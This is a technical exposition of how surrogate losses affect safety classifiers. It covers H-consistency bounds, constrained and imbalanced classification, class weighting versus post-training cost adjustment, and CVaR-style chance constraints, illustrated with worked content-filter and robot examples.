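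They also proved that more data wouldn't close the gap. In one example, eight points are spaced evenly around a circle, each in its own class. Four have a probability of 20% each, and the four between them have 5% each. Linear scores can classify all eight correctly, but those that minimize the LogitBoost loss get all four rare points wrong, for an error rate of 20%. At each rare point, the correct class scores 0.40, while the common classes on either side each score 1.47.

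This happens because the LogitBoost loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. At a common point, it keeps lowering the scores of all the other classes even after the common class has the highest score. One of those classes is the neighboring rare class, and a linear model can't lower its score there without also lowering it at the rare point. The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on how far the correct class's score is above the highest other score, and it stops changing the scores once that lead reaches 1.

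Long and Servedio proved that minimizing the Crammer–Singer loss brings the error to zero whenever the model class contains a perfect rule and allows scores to be multiplied by any constant. Multiplying the perfect rule's scores by a large enough constant puts the correct class ahead by at least 1 on nearly every input, which makes the loss nearly zero. The loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so any rule in the class with a loss near zero also has an error rate near zero. The same argument works for cross-entropy with a softmax, the usual loss for neural networks, because it goes to zero under the same scaling and is at least ln 2 on every mistake.

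The argument needs a perfect rule in the class, though, and Mao and colleagues object that this typically doesn't hold in practice.

### Three cases and one requirement

Suppose a company screens requests that users have reported, using only the number of banned terms in each request. A fifth of the requests contain none (case 0), three fifths contain one (case 1) and a fifth contain two (case 2). The chance that a request is unsafe is 35% in case 1 and 85% in the other two cases. It is high in case 0 because people who know the list avoid the terms on it. The Bayes rule flags cases 0 and 2 and passes case 1, with an error rate of 27%.

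An auditor objects to a filter that blocks a request with no banned terms and passes one with a banned term. The company must therefore flag all higher cases whenever it flags a case. Four rules remain: flag nothing, flag only case 2, flag cases 1 and 2, or flag everything. Flagging only case 2 misses the unsafe requests in cases 0 and 1 and gives false alarms in case 2, so its error rate is

0.2 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.17 + 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.41.

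Flagging everything gives only false alarms:

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 + 0.39 + 0.03 = 0.45.

Now let the company train with the exponential loss. The scores may take any values, as long as the set of flagged cases is one of the four. On the correct side of zero, the lowest conditional risk is 2√(η(1 − η)), which is 0.714 for cases 0 and 2 and 0.954 for case 1. On the wrong side the best available score is as close to zero as possible, with a conditional risk of 1. The lowest exponential loss is therefore

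- flagging only case 2: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.954 + 0.2 × 0.714 = 0.915,
- flagging everything: 0.2 × 0.714 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.714 = 0.886.

Going from 0.915 to 0.886 lowers the surrogate and raises the error rate from 41% to 45%. With the hinge loss, the lowest conditional risk on the correct side is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is 0.3 for cases 0 and 2 and 0.7 for case 1. On the wrong side it is again 1. This gives

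- flagging only case 2: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.68,
- flagging everything: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72.

| Cases flagged | Error rate | Lowest exponential loss | Lowest hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.972 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.915 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.59 | 0.943 | 0.86 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.886 | 0.72 |

Of the two best rules, one wrongly passes case 0 and the other wrongly flags case 1. Passing case 0 adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the error rate, and flagging case 1 adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so passing case 0 is better. But passing case 0 adds 0.057 to the exponential loss, while flagging case 1 adds only 0.028. The exponential loss's penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the label probabilities (the ψ-transform of the previous section), so it gives too little weight to mistakes on ambiguous inputs, and case 1 is both ambiguous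 and common. The exponential loss is therefore lowest for flagging everything, as are the logistic and squared losses.

### The minimizability gap

An H-consistency bound restates the guarantee from the previous section for a particular model class H. It compares a rule f with the best rule in H instead of the Bayes rule. In the form that Mao and colleagues use, it is

R(f) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ( R_φ(f) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H) ),

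where R*(H) and R_φ*(H) are the lowest error rate and the lowest expected surrogate loss in H, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. For the hinge loss, Γ(u) = u. For the exponential loss, Γ(u) = √(2u − u²).

M(H) and M_φ(H) are the minimizability gaps for the two losses. Each gap is the lowest expected loss that a single rule in H can achieve, minus the expected loss from choosing the best rule in H separately for each input. The gap is therefore the extra expected loss from having to use one rule for every input, and it is never negative.

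In the three-case example, the best allowed rule has an error rate of 0.41. Choosing the best allowed rule separately for each case would give 0.27, so M(H) is 0.14. The same calculation for the exponential loss gives 0.886 − 0.858, or 0.028. Even if training reaches the lowest exponential loss in the class, the right side of the bound is Γ(0.028), or about 0.23. Subtracting 0.14 leaves about 0.09, so the trained rule may be up to 9 percentage points worse than the best allowed one. In this example it is 4 points worse. For the hinge loss, the surrogate gap is 0.68 − 0.54 = 0.14, which cancels M(H), so the bound guarantees that training to the lowest hinge loss in the class gives a rule as good as the best allowed one.

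Mohri and Zhong call a class complete if its rules can give any score at any single input. For complete classes, such as the one in the example, the best values at each input are the same as with no restriction, so the H-consistency bound is the earlier excess-risk bound with its terms rearranged. The bounds provide new information when the class also limits the scores at single inputs. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives them for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, and the results depend on how large the parameters may be. For example, if no score can go beyond 0.1 in either direction, the right decision lowers the hinge loss by only a tenth as much as a score of 1 would, and the guarantee is ten times weaker.

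### Which losses rank the allowed rules correctly

The hinge loss got the three-case example right for a reason. In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026) study requirements that limit which sets of inputs a detector may flag but leave the scores free to range from −1 to 1. They ask when a surrogate ranks all the allowed sets in the same order as the error rate does.

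Adding an input of probability p to the flagged set changes the error rate by p(1 − 2η) and the lowest surrogate loss by pΔ(η), where Δ(η) is the lowest conditional risk with the input flagged minus the lowest with it passed. If Δ(η) = c(1 − 2η) for some positive constant c, the two changes are always proportional, so the surrogate ranks every pair of sets correctly for any distribution and any list of allowed sets.

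Kitagawa and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary for a calibrated loss. If Δ isn't proportional to 1 − 2η, there are two values of η for which the surrogate and the error rate weigh mistakes differently. Suppose two inputs have these values and both are probably safe. One rule flags only the first input, and another flags only the second. As probability shifts from one input to the other, the two rules tie at one point under the surrogate and at a different point under the error rate. For any distribution between those points, the surrogate ranks the rules in the wrong order. The argument for other combinations of η is similar.

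For the hinge loss, Δ(η) is exactly 1 − 2η. In the table above, each hinge loss is the error rate plus 0.27, the Bayes risk. The exponential, logistic and squared losses all fail the condition. A linear rate isn't enough either, because it only requires the penalty for a mistake to be at least proportional to the error, while the ranking requires exact proportionality.

Among the standard convex losses, only the hinge preserves the ranking. Kitagawa and colleagues conclude that only hinge losses do so, but their condition is slightly wider. The sigmoid loss also satisfies it, because its values at m and −m always add up to 1, though it isn't convex. Mohri and Zhong's linear-core loss satisfies it when the scores stay between −1 and 1, where it equals the hinge loss plus a constant.

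In this setting, even if training is imperfect, a detector's error rate exceeds that of the best allowed rule by at most the amount by which its hinge loss exceeds the lowest allowed hinge loss. The result also holds for weighted errors if the developer multiplies the hinge loss by the same weights. If a miss counts double in the three-case example, the weighted error is 0.79 for flagging only case 2 and 0.45 for flagging everything, and minimizing the weighted hinge loss correctly leads to flagging everything.

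### Restricting the scores as well

Developers rarely search over scores of every possible form, because that search is usually hard. They restrict the score to a convenient form, and the guarantee can then fail even for the hinge loss.

Suppose the company in the example uses a straight-line score, a + b·x, where x is the number of banned terms. As long as the scores s₀, s₁ and s₂ stay between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is

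1 − 0.14·s₀ + 0.18·s₁ − 0.14·s₂.

On a straight line, s₁ is the average of s₀ and s₂, so the hinge loss simplifies to 1 − 0.10·s₁. It is lowest, at 0.90, when all three scores are 1 and the filter flags everything. Larger scores don't lower it further. The line x − 1.5 flags only case 2 and has a lower error rate than flagging everything, but any line that lets case 1 through has a hinge loss of at least 1. Kitagawa and colleagues show the same kind of failure with increasing straight lines.

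They give two conditions that together prevent it:

- For every threshold t above −1 and up to 1, flagging the inputs that score at least t must be an allowed rule.
- For every allowed rule, the class must contain the score that is 1 on the inputs the rule flags and −1 on the rest.

The proof uses the fact that, when scores stay between −1 and 1, the hinge loss equals the integral of the error rate at threshold t over all t from −1 to 1. If every threshold gives an allowed rule, this integral is at least twice the lowest allowed error rate, and the two-valued score for the best allowed rule attains that bound. In the example, the bound is 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. With straight lines that never slope downward, every threshold gives an allowed rule, but the two-valued score is unavailable because no line goes through −1, −1 and 1.

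The class of all scores that never decrease from case 0 to case 2 meets both conditions. In this example, requiring such scores also means that minimizing the exponential loss now gives the best allowed filter. Cases 0 and 1 share a score of −0.05, and the filter flags only case 2, with a loss of 0.942 compared with 0.943 for flagging everything. The outcome therefore depends on both the loss and how the developer builds the requirement into the model.

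However, the two conditions protect only exact minimizers, and gradient descent normally stops near a minimum rather than at it. Kitagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally likely inputs, the first certainly unsafe and the second certainly safe, where flagging the first requires flagging the second. The best allowed error rate is 50%. Scores of −0.001 for the first input and 0.001 for the second satisfy the requirement, and their hinge loss of 1.001 is close to the minimum of 1. But they flag only the safe input, so every decision is wrong.

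This problem can be avoided for nondecreasing scores. The hinge loss is linear in scores between −1 and 1, so a standard linear program can find an exact minimum on the training data. Kitagawa and colleagues tested this on records of 9,223 applicants to a US job-training programme, seeking a rule that prioritizes people with less education and lower earnings. On the 2,306 held-out applicants, the learned rule gained an estimated $626 per person over treating nobody, compared with $67 for treating everybody. The 95% interval for the learned rule's gain runs from −$618 to $1,869, and they didn't test other losses. The experiment therefore shows that the method runs on real data, but not that the hinge loss gives better decisions.

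### Would a larger model help?

One could reasonably object that these problems come from small model classes, while modern networks are large. Mao and colleagues note that the minimizability gaps never exceed the approximation errors and vanish when the class contains every function. Even a modest enlargement can be enough. In *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, Zhang and Agarwal (2020) revisited the failure that Long and Servedio identified and found that the logistic loss, applied to each class separately, recovers the correct linear rule when minimized over a better-chosen class of scores, which Zhong describes as piecewise linear.

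For a filter with no outside requirement, a large network mostly removes the risk that the class excludes the best rule. Training may still fail to find that rule, and scores fitted to the training examples may be wrong on new ones.

An outside requirement is different because it excludes the Bayes rule no matter how large the network is. In the three-case example, the auditor's condition was the only limit on the scores, and the exponential loss still led to the wrong rule. More parameters or data would only bring training closer to flagging everything. Kitagawa and colleagues give several examples of such requirements: a decision tree that people can read, a credit rating that must never fall when an applicant's finances improve, and equal rates of positive decisions for two groups (the limits on rates in a later section are of this kind). These requirements come from law or policy, so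 there's no reason to expect the Bayes rule to meet them.

Kitagawa and colleagues proved that if the requirement limits only the flagged set, and some allowed set achieves the Bayes risk, then minimizing any calibrated loss leads to a rule that achieves it too. A developer can get some idea of whether this applies by training a detector without the requirement and checking whether its decisions comply. In the example they wouldn't, since an unrestricted detector would flag cases 0 and 2 and pass case 1.

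A large model could still help in two stages. The company would first train it with the logistic loss and no requirement, and it would learn the probabilities 85%, 35% and 85%. The company could then use these to calculate the error rate of each allowed rule and pick the rule with the lowest. This is easy with four rules, but with thousands of inputs and a complicated requirement, the second stage can become the kind of search over error counts that surrogates were meant to avoid.

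## What happens when violations are rare?

When violations are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still have a low error rate.

Suppose a chatbot produces 100,000 outputs, and 100 of them are violations. The base rate, the share of cases that are violations before any filtering, is 0.1%. A detector that flags nothing makes 100 errors, so its error rate is also 0.1%. A detector that catches 90 of the violations and raises 200 false alarms makes 210 errors. Its error rate is about twice as high, although most operators would prefer it.

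### When flagging nothing is the best rule

More training won't necessarily help, because the Bayes rule, which minimizes the expected error rate, can be to flag nothing. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are violations, and 1,000 of the outputs look suspicious. Each suspicious output has an 8% chance of being unsafe, so together they contain 80 of the violations, and the other outputs contain the remaining 20. Every output is more likely to be safe than unsafe, so the Bayes rule flags none of them. Flagging the suspicious ones would catch 80 violations but add 920 false alarms, raising the error rate from 0.10% to 0.94%.

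Minimizing a calibrated loss therefore leads to a detector that flags nothing. With the logistic loss, the ideal score is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is about −2.4 for the suspicious outputs and −8.5 for the rest. Both scores are negative, but an operator can still catch the 80 violations by flagging every score above −5. With the hinge loss, the ideal score is −1 for both groups, so no threshold can separate them. The property that made the hinge loss rank restricted rules correctly doesn't help an operator who later wants a different threshold.

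### Dividing by the base rate

Even when a perfect detector exists, a small excess error can hide many misses. In that case the Bayes risk is zero, and the excess error ε is simply the error rate. Misses are some of the errors, so the probability of a miss is at most ε. The share of violations that the detector misses is that probability divided by the base rate π, so

share of violations missed ≤ ε/π.

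With ε = 0.0005 and π = 0.001, the bound is one half. A detector guaranteed to be within 0.05 percentage points of perfect could still miss 50 of the 100 violations.

The earlier bounds guarantee an excess error of at most ε if the excess logistic loss is at most ε·ln 2 when labels are certain, or about ε²/2 in general.

| Misses allowed per 100 violations | Excess error | Logistic excess needed, labels certain | Logistic excess needed, general bound |
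|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.00035 | 0.000000125 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000069 | 0.000000005 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000069 | 0.00000000005 |

A detector that ignores its input and gives every output a score of −6.9, which corresponds to a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, flags nothing. Yet its mean logistic loss is only 0.0079. The loss would have to be 23 times smaller to guarantee that a detector catches at least half of the violations.

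Ambiguous labels make the problem worse, because the number of violations a detector misses can exceed the number of errors it makes beyond the Bayes rule's. Suppose all 100 violations are among 160 outputs that each have a 62.5% chance of being unsafe. The Bayes rule flags all 160 and makes 60 errors, all false alarms. A detector that flags nothing makes 100 errors, so its excess error is only 0.0004, although it misses every violation. Its excess logistic loss can be as low as 0.00005.

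### Setting a price on misses

These problems come from the target, so the usual remedy is to change it. Suppose a miss costs as much as c false alarms. Passing an output then has an expected cost of c·η, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − η, so the best rule flags it when

η > 1/(1 + c).

If a miss costs 99 false alarms, the threshold falls from 50% to 1%, and the best rule flags the 1,000 suspicious outputs.

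A developer can apply this weight during training or afterwards. During training, the developer multiplies the loss on each violation by c. For the logistic loss, this adds ln c to the ideal score. With c = 99, it adds 4.6, which moves the suspicious outputs from −2.4 to 2.2 and the others from −8.5 to −3.9. To apply the weight afterwards, the developer trains without it and flags every score above −4.6. If training is perfect and the model can give any score to any input, the two methods produce identical decisions. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and the choice of method matters.

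Many researchers use the balanced error, which adds the error rates of each class. With two classes, it is the share of violations missed plus the share of safe outputs flagged. Flagging nothing and flagging everything both give a balanced error of 1, while flagging the 1,000 suspicious outputs gives 0.20 + 0.009, or about 0.21.

Despite its neutral-sounding name, the balanced error also weights misses against false alarms. In the example, it counts one miss as much as 999 false alarms, because there are 999 safe outputs for every unsafe one. The best rule under this error therefore blocks any output whose chance of being unsafe exceeds the base rate of 0.1%. If 10,000 outputs each had a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, the rule would block all of them to catch about 20 violations. An operator who wouldn't accept that trade should choose c directly.

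Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021, targets the balanced error without weights. During training, the developer adds τ·ln p(y) to the score of each class y, where p(y) is that class's share of the data, and leaves this term out at deployment. To compensate for the term, the model learns higher scores for rare classes. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong proved in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) that the method is consistent for the balanced error only when τ = 1. With two labels, changing τ changes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. In the example, τ = ½ gives a threshold of 3.1%, which corresponds to counting one miss as much as about 32 false alarms.

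### Guarantees for the balanced error

Cortes and colleagues also derived H-consistency bounds for these losses. Let t be the surrogate excess and p the share of the rarest class. If the model class can produce any scores and contains the best rule, the excess balanced error is at most √(2t)/p for logit adjustment with τ = 1. For class-weighted cross-entropy, which divides each example's loss by its class's share of the data, it is at most √(2t)/√p. When p is 0.001, these bounds guarantee an excess balanced error of at most 0.1 only if t is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ for logit adjustment and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for class weighting.

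The two values of t are in different units because the weighted loss counts each violation a thousand times. The paper nevertheless describes the second guarantee as significantly stronger.

For class weighting, a shorter argument removes the base rate from the bound. With two labels, the weighted loss is twice the ordinary loss on an imaginary population where half the cases are violations, and the balanced error is twice the error rate on that population. By the ordinary logistic bound, the excess balanced error is at most 2√t when the surrogate excess is t. A surrogate excess of 0.0025 therefore guarantees an excess balanced error of at most 0.1.

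The remaining problem is that rare violations provide little data. The 100 violations carry half the total weight, so a few mislabeled or unusual ones can change the measured loss considerably.

Cortes and colleagues proposed two families of losses. One generalizes logit adjustment by replacing the logarithm in cross-entropy with a power function. The other combines class weights with a separate margin setting for each class. They tested both on three image collections, removing images until the most common class was 100 or 1,000 times as large as the rarest. The table gives the average error rate per class on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, over five runs. Class sizes decrease gradually in the long-tailed version, while every class in the step version is either common or rare.

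| Training loss | Long-tailed | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 36.6% |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Logit-adjusted, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| Class weights with class-dependent margins | 21.9% | 25.7% |
| Generalized logit-adjusted | 20.7% | 24.8% |

Logit adjustment beat plain cross-entropy in all twelve settings, and both new losses beat logit adjustment in every one. Class weighting did worse than plain cross-entropy in eleven, though some of the differences were small. This is surprising because class weighting was designed for the quantity being measured.

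The new loss with class-dependent margins performed best in all six settings with an imbalance ratio of 1,000, and the generalized logit-adjusted loss performed best in all six with a ratio of 100. The results at 1,000 deserve less weight because the researchers thinned the test sets in the same way as the training sets. This left the rarest class of CIFAR-10 with about ten test images at a ratio of 100 and only one at 1,000.

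### Different margins for different classes

The class-dependent margins come from *Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts with the case where a detector can separate the training data perfectly. Any boundary in the gap between the violations and the safe outputs would do this, so the problem is choosing where in the gap to put it.

Cortes and colleagues make each class's distance from the boundary proportional to the cube root of its number of examples. With 100 violations and 99,900 safe outputs, the boundary is 9% of the way from the violations to the safe outputs. An earlier method called LDAM uses the inverse fourth root, which puts the boundary 85% of the way across. The placements differ because Cortes and colleagues target the ordinary error rate, while the analysis behind LDAM targets the balanced error. An operator worried about new violations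 that look a little milder than the old ones would prefer LDAM's placement.

They proved an H-consistency bound for a loss that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the margin increases and stays flat on either side. The flat parts give gradient descent nothing to follow, so their algorithm, IMMAX, uses a smooth or hinge-type loss instead. For the logistic version with two labels, the expected loss at one input is

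η·ln(1 + exp(−s/ρ₊)) + (1 − η)·ln(1 + exp(s/ρ₋)),

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the margin settings for violations and safe outputs. Its slope at s = 0 is negative only when η is above ρ₊/(ρ₊ + ρ₋). If ρ₋ is ten times ρ₊, as the cube-root rule recommends here, the best score is positive for any output with more than a 9% chance of being unsafe. So on ambiguous data the logistic version of IMMAX acts like a price of ten false alarms per miss, and it isn't consistent for the ordinary error rate that it targets.

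IMMAX had the highest accuracy in all eighteen experimental settings, 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points above the next-best loss. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 200, it reached 80.5%, compared with 78.8% for cross-entropy and 67.5% for reweighting. The test sets were as imbalanced as the training sets, so these accuracies mostly reflect performance on the common classes and are weak evidence about rare violations.

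*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to deferral, where a small model called a router decides which of several experts should handle each input. A safety team might use a router to send difficult cases to a stronger model or a human reviewer. If one expert is the best choice for most inputs, a router that always chooses that expert can have a low average loss, just as a detector that flags nothing can when violations are rare.

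One experiment compared a new method, MILD, with an existing one, TDEF. Each method assigned mathematics and history questions to three experts, which were language models with 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. When only errors counted, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of questions. TDEF sent it 99.6% of them, and MILD sent it 83.3%. But TDEF's average loss was 0.438 and MILD's was 0.425, each with a standard deviation of 0.08, so there is little evidence that MILD sent the right questions to the smaller models.

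The difference was clearer with an added penalty for computation. The largest model was then the best choice for 31.2% of questions. TDEF sent every question to the smallest model and had a loss of 0.928, while MILD sent 17.9% to the largest and had a loss of 0.813. Class-weighted cross-entropy had a loss of 0.942.

Cortes and colleagues state an H-consistency bound of √(2t) for MILD's logistic loss with any choice of margins. The bound holds when the margins are equal, but the slope calculation above shows that it fails when they aren't. With two experts and margins of 1 and 10, the loss is lowest when the router chooses the first expert, even if that expert is the right choice only 10% of the time. In their comparison, equal margins gave a loss of 0.884 and the recommended unequal ones gave 0.822. Much of MILD's improvement therefore came from using unequal margins, for which the bound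 fails.

### Why weights can fade

One reason for the poor results of class weighting is that a large network can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights matter most when a model has to make some errors, because they determine which ones it makes. A network that fits every example doesn't face that trade-off.

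For example, suppose there is one violation at x = 1 and one safe output at x = −1, the score is w·x + b, and the exponential loss has a weight of c on the violation. For any fixed w, the loss is lowest when b = ½·ln c, which puts the boundary at x = −ln(c)/(2w). With c = 256 and w = 5, the boundary is at −0.55, well toward the safe side. But both examples are already on the correct side, so training can keep lowering the loss by increasing w. At w = 50, the boundary is at −0.055, almost at the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

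Earlier theory had shown that gradient descent behaves this way for linear models on separable data. The learned boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which depends only on where the examples are.

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same happens in ordinary networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test pictures the networks labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure uses majority votes of nine networks, which makes agreement more likely. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned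 the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect. In the small example, it would stop w from growing. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, also helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't. With an L2 penalty, how much a miss counts depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with safety.

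*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained this fading formally. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit of weights depends partly on how they change the margin. Weights can therefore still help a developer who stops training early.

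Fading would make weighted training no different from ordinary training. It doesn't explain why weighted training sometimes does worse.

### Applying the costs after training

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using the same costs. In the first, they trained a network on a cross-entropy loss that gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. In the second, they trained it on ordinary cross-entropy, then multiplied each class's predicted probability by its weight and rescaled the results to sum to 1. If pneumonia is the class with the higher weight and there is one alternative, a predicted probability of 2% becomes 99 × 0.02/(99 × 0.02 + 0.98), or 67%. The adjustment has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 1%.

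Their first application was diagnosis from chest X-rays. They used 91,324 images, each with a single label, and trained a 121-layer network for 40 passes through the training data. The second was classifying images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer that others had already trained on a larger dataset. For CIFAR, they gave the extra weight to the most difficult class. For the X-rays, they also ran a version that weighted each disease by the inverse of its frequency.

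Both methods were judged by the weighted loss on test images, though only the first method was trained on that loss. They were also judged by the value of their final decisions, with each correct decision weighted by its class. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Decision value: weights in training | Decision value: weights afterwards |
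|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

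Applying the weights after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every row. In every row except infiltration, even its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, its loss was lower after every pass through the data.

The decisions improved much less than the loss. For cats, the loss fell by 27% and the decision value rose by 0.001, and for two of the diseases the decision value didn't change at all. For pneumonia, the weighted loss was not always lowest at the point in training where the decisions were best. Autor and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the decision value changes in jumps and depends heavily on single cases of a rare disease. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, so if the test set was similar, it had only about 55 pneumonia cases.

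The costs did have to be applied at some stage, either during training or afterwards. For pneumonia, networks trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than weighted training on both measures. This result also counts against the simpler explanation that unweighted estimates are just more accurate, because then the unadjusted predictions should also have done better than weighted training.

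Their own explanation is that a classifier has to estimate how likely each class is and then choose an answer given those estimates. Weights correct the choice but can reduce the benefit of better estimates. With two classes weighted 99:1, the best prediction is 92% when the true chance is 10%, and 99% when it is 50%. These predictions are close, so a network gains little by learning to tell such cases apart. Suppose it learns that a group of images with an average chance of 30% is half 10% cases and half 50% cases. If both sets of weights have the same total, this lowers the weighted loss by about a thirteenth as much as it lowers the unweighted loss.

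This explanation may apply less well to very rare violations. If the network instead splits a group with an average chance of 1% into halves with chances of 0.1% and 1.9%, the weighted loss falls slightly more than the unweighted one. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights increase the reward for learning at extreme probabilities. They also report that three of them found an effect in the same direction in earlier work on predicting only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, but it was too small to matter much in practice. A detector that only separates safe from unsafe outputs is closer to the pneumonia case than to the ones in the table.

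Even when it is no more accurate, adjusting the threshold after training lets an operator change how much a miss counts without retraining the detector. This requires a loss that leads to usable probabilities, such as the logistic loss, and estimates that are accurate near the new threshold. Weighted training may still be better for a small model that can't fit the training data, because the weights then determine which cases the model fits well.

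## When does a smooth constraint keep true violations under the limit?

To weight misses against false alarms, an operator has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Many operators would find it easier to set a maximum violation rate, for example that at most 5% of a robot's runs may break the speed limit, and then ask for the most useful robot that meets that requirement. This is a rate constraint. Optimization researchers call it a chance constraint because it limits the chance that g is above zero on a random run.

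The violation count inside the constraint has no useful gradient, so the developer again replaces it with a surrogate. To keep true violations under the limit, it is enough for this surrogate to be at least as large as the count. Its minimum doesn't have to be in the right place, which was the reason calibration mattered for the training objective.

### Surrogates that stay above the count

A dominating surrogate ψ(g) is never below the indicator, so its average is an upper limit on the violation rate:

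P(g > 0) ≤ E[ψ(g)].

If the expected surrogate is at most 5%, the violation rate is therefore at most 5%. This bound holds for any model class and any distribution of cases, even if training doesn't get close to a minimum. It also holds for surrogates that fail the calibration test, such as the loss with a kink at zero.

The constraint is hard to satisfy. With the hinge, ψ(g) = max(0, 1 + g), a 5% limit means that the values of ψ over 100 runs can add up to at most 5. Every violation adds more than 1, and a safe run adds nothing only if g is −1 or lower. For a robot with a limit of 1 metre per second, that means standing still. A run at 0.9 metres per second is safe but adds 0.9, so six such runs exceed the allowed total. With the exponential surrogate, exp(g), even a robot that never moves fails the constraint, because every run adds at least 0.37.

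The developer can fix this by changing the scale. If ψ(g) dominates the indicator, so does ψ(g/t) for any positive t. With t = 0.1, the hinge is zero for any run at 0.9 metres per second or slower. The tradeoff is that the hinge is larger for violations, rising from 1.3 to 4 for a run at 1.3 metres per second.

### Averaging the worst runs

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, worked out which surrogate and scale give the least strict constraint. They considered every convex, nondecreasing function ψ that is never negative, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 above zero. Since ψ is convex, it never goes below the line 1 + a·g, where a is its slope just to the right of zero. It is also never negative, so it is at least max(0, 1 + a·g), which is a hinge. The slope a only changes the scale, and t already takes care of that. No convex surrogate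 of this kind therefore does better than the hinge with the best t. With α as the limit, the constraint is

E[max(0, g + t)] ≤ α·t for some t > 0.

This is the same as limiting the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, an approach that Nemirovski and Shapiro credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a 5% limit, the CVaR of g is its mean over the worst 5% of runs, and the constraint requires this mean to be at most zero. If more than 5% of runs were violations, g would be above zero on all of the worst 5%, so its mean over them would also be above zero, violating the constraint.

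CVaR is the minimum of τ + E[max(0, g − τ)]/α over all τ, and the 95th percentile of g is a minimizing τ. Substituting τ = −t turns "CVaR ≤ 0" into the hinge constraint above.

If g is convex in the parameters, the constraint is convex in the parameters and the extra variable t together. If the objective is convex too, a standard solver can find the best solution. For a neural network, g is usually not convex in the parameters. The guarantee still holds for any parameters that satisfy the constraint, but training may not find the best ones.

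In the three sets of 100 runs below, g is measured in tenths of a metre per second, so −1 means a speed of 0.9 metres per second.

| Runs | Mean of g | Violation rate | Mean of the worst five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at −1, 40 at +1 | −0.20 | 40% | +1.00 |
| 95 at −1, 5 at +2 | −0.85 | 5% | +2.00 |
| 95 at −1, 4 at −0.1, 1 at +0.3 | −0.95 | 1% | −0.02 |

The first set satisfies a constraint that the mean of g be at most zero, although 40% of its runs are violations. The safe runs offset the unsafe ones in the mean, which can happen because g itself doesn't dominate the indicator. (Some training methods for language models limit an average cost in this way, as a later section explains.) The set does not satisfy the tail constraint.

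The second set meets the true limit of 5% exactly but fails the tail constraint because its worst five runs average +2. The third set meets both the limit and the constraint. With t = 1, its hinge losses are 1.3 for the violation and 0.9 for each of the four near misses, for a total of 4.9 out of 5.

Whether rejecting the second set is a mistake depends on what the operator wants. The tail constraint limits both how bad violations are and how common they are, and an operator may want both. If only the frequency matters, the constraint is too strict. For example, if g follows a normal distribution, the true limit requires its mean to be at least 1.64 standard deviations below zero, while the tail constraint requires 2.06. The robot could then break the speed limit on only about 2% of runs, although 5% would be acceptable. With the exponential surrogate at its best scale, the mean has to be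 at least 2.45 standard deviations below zero, which allows violations on only 0.7% of runs.

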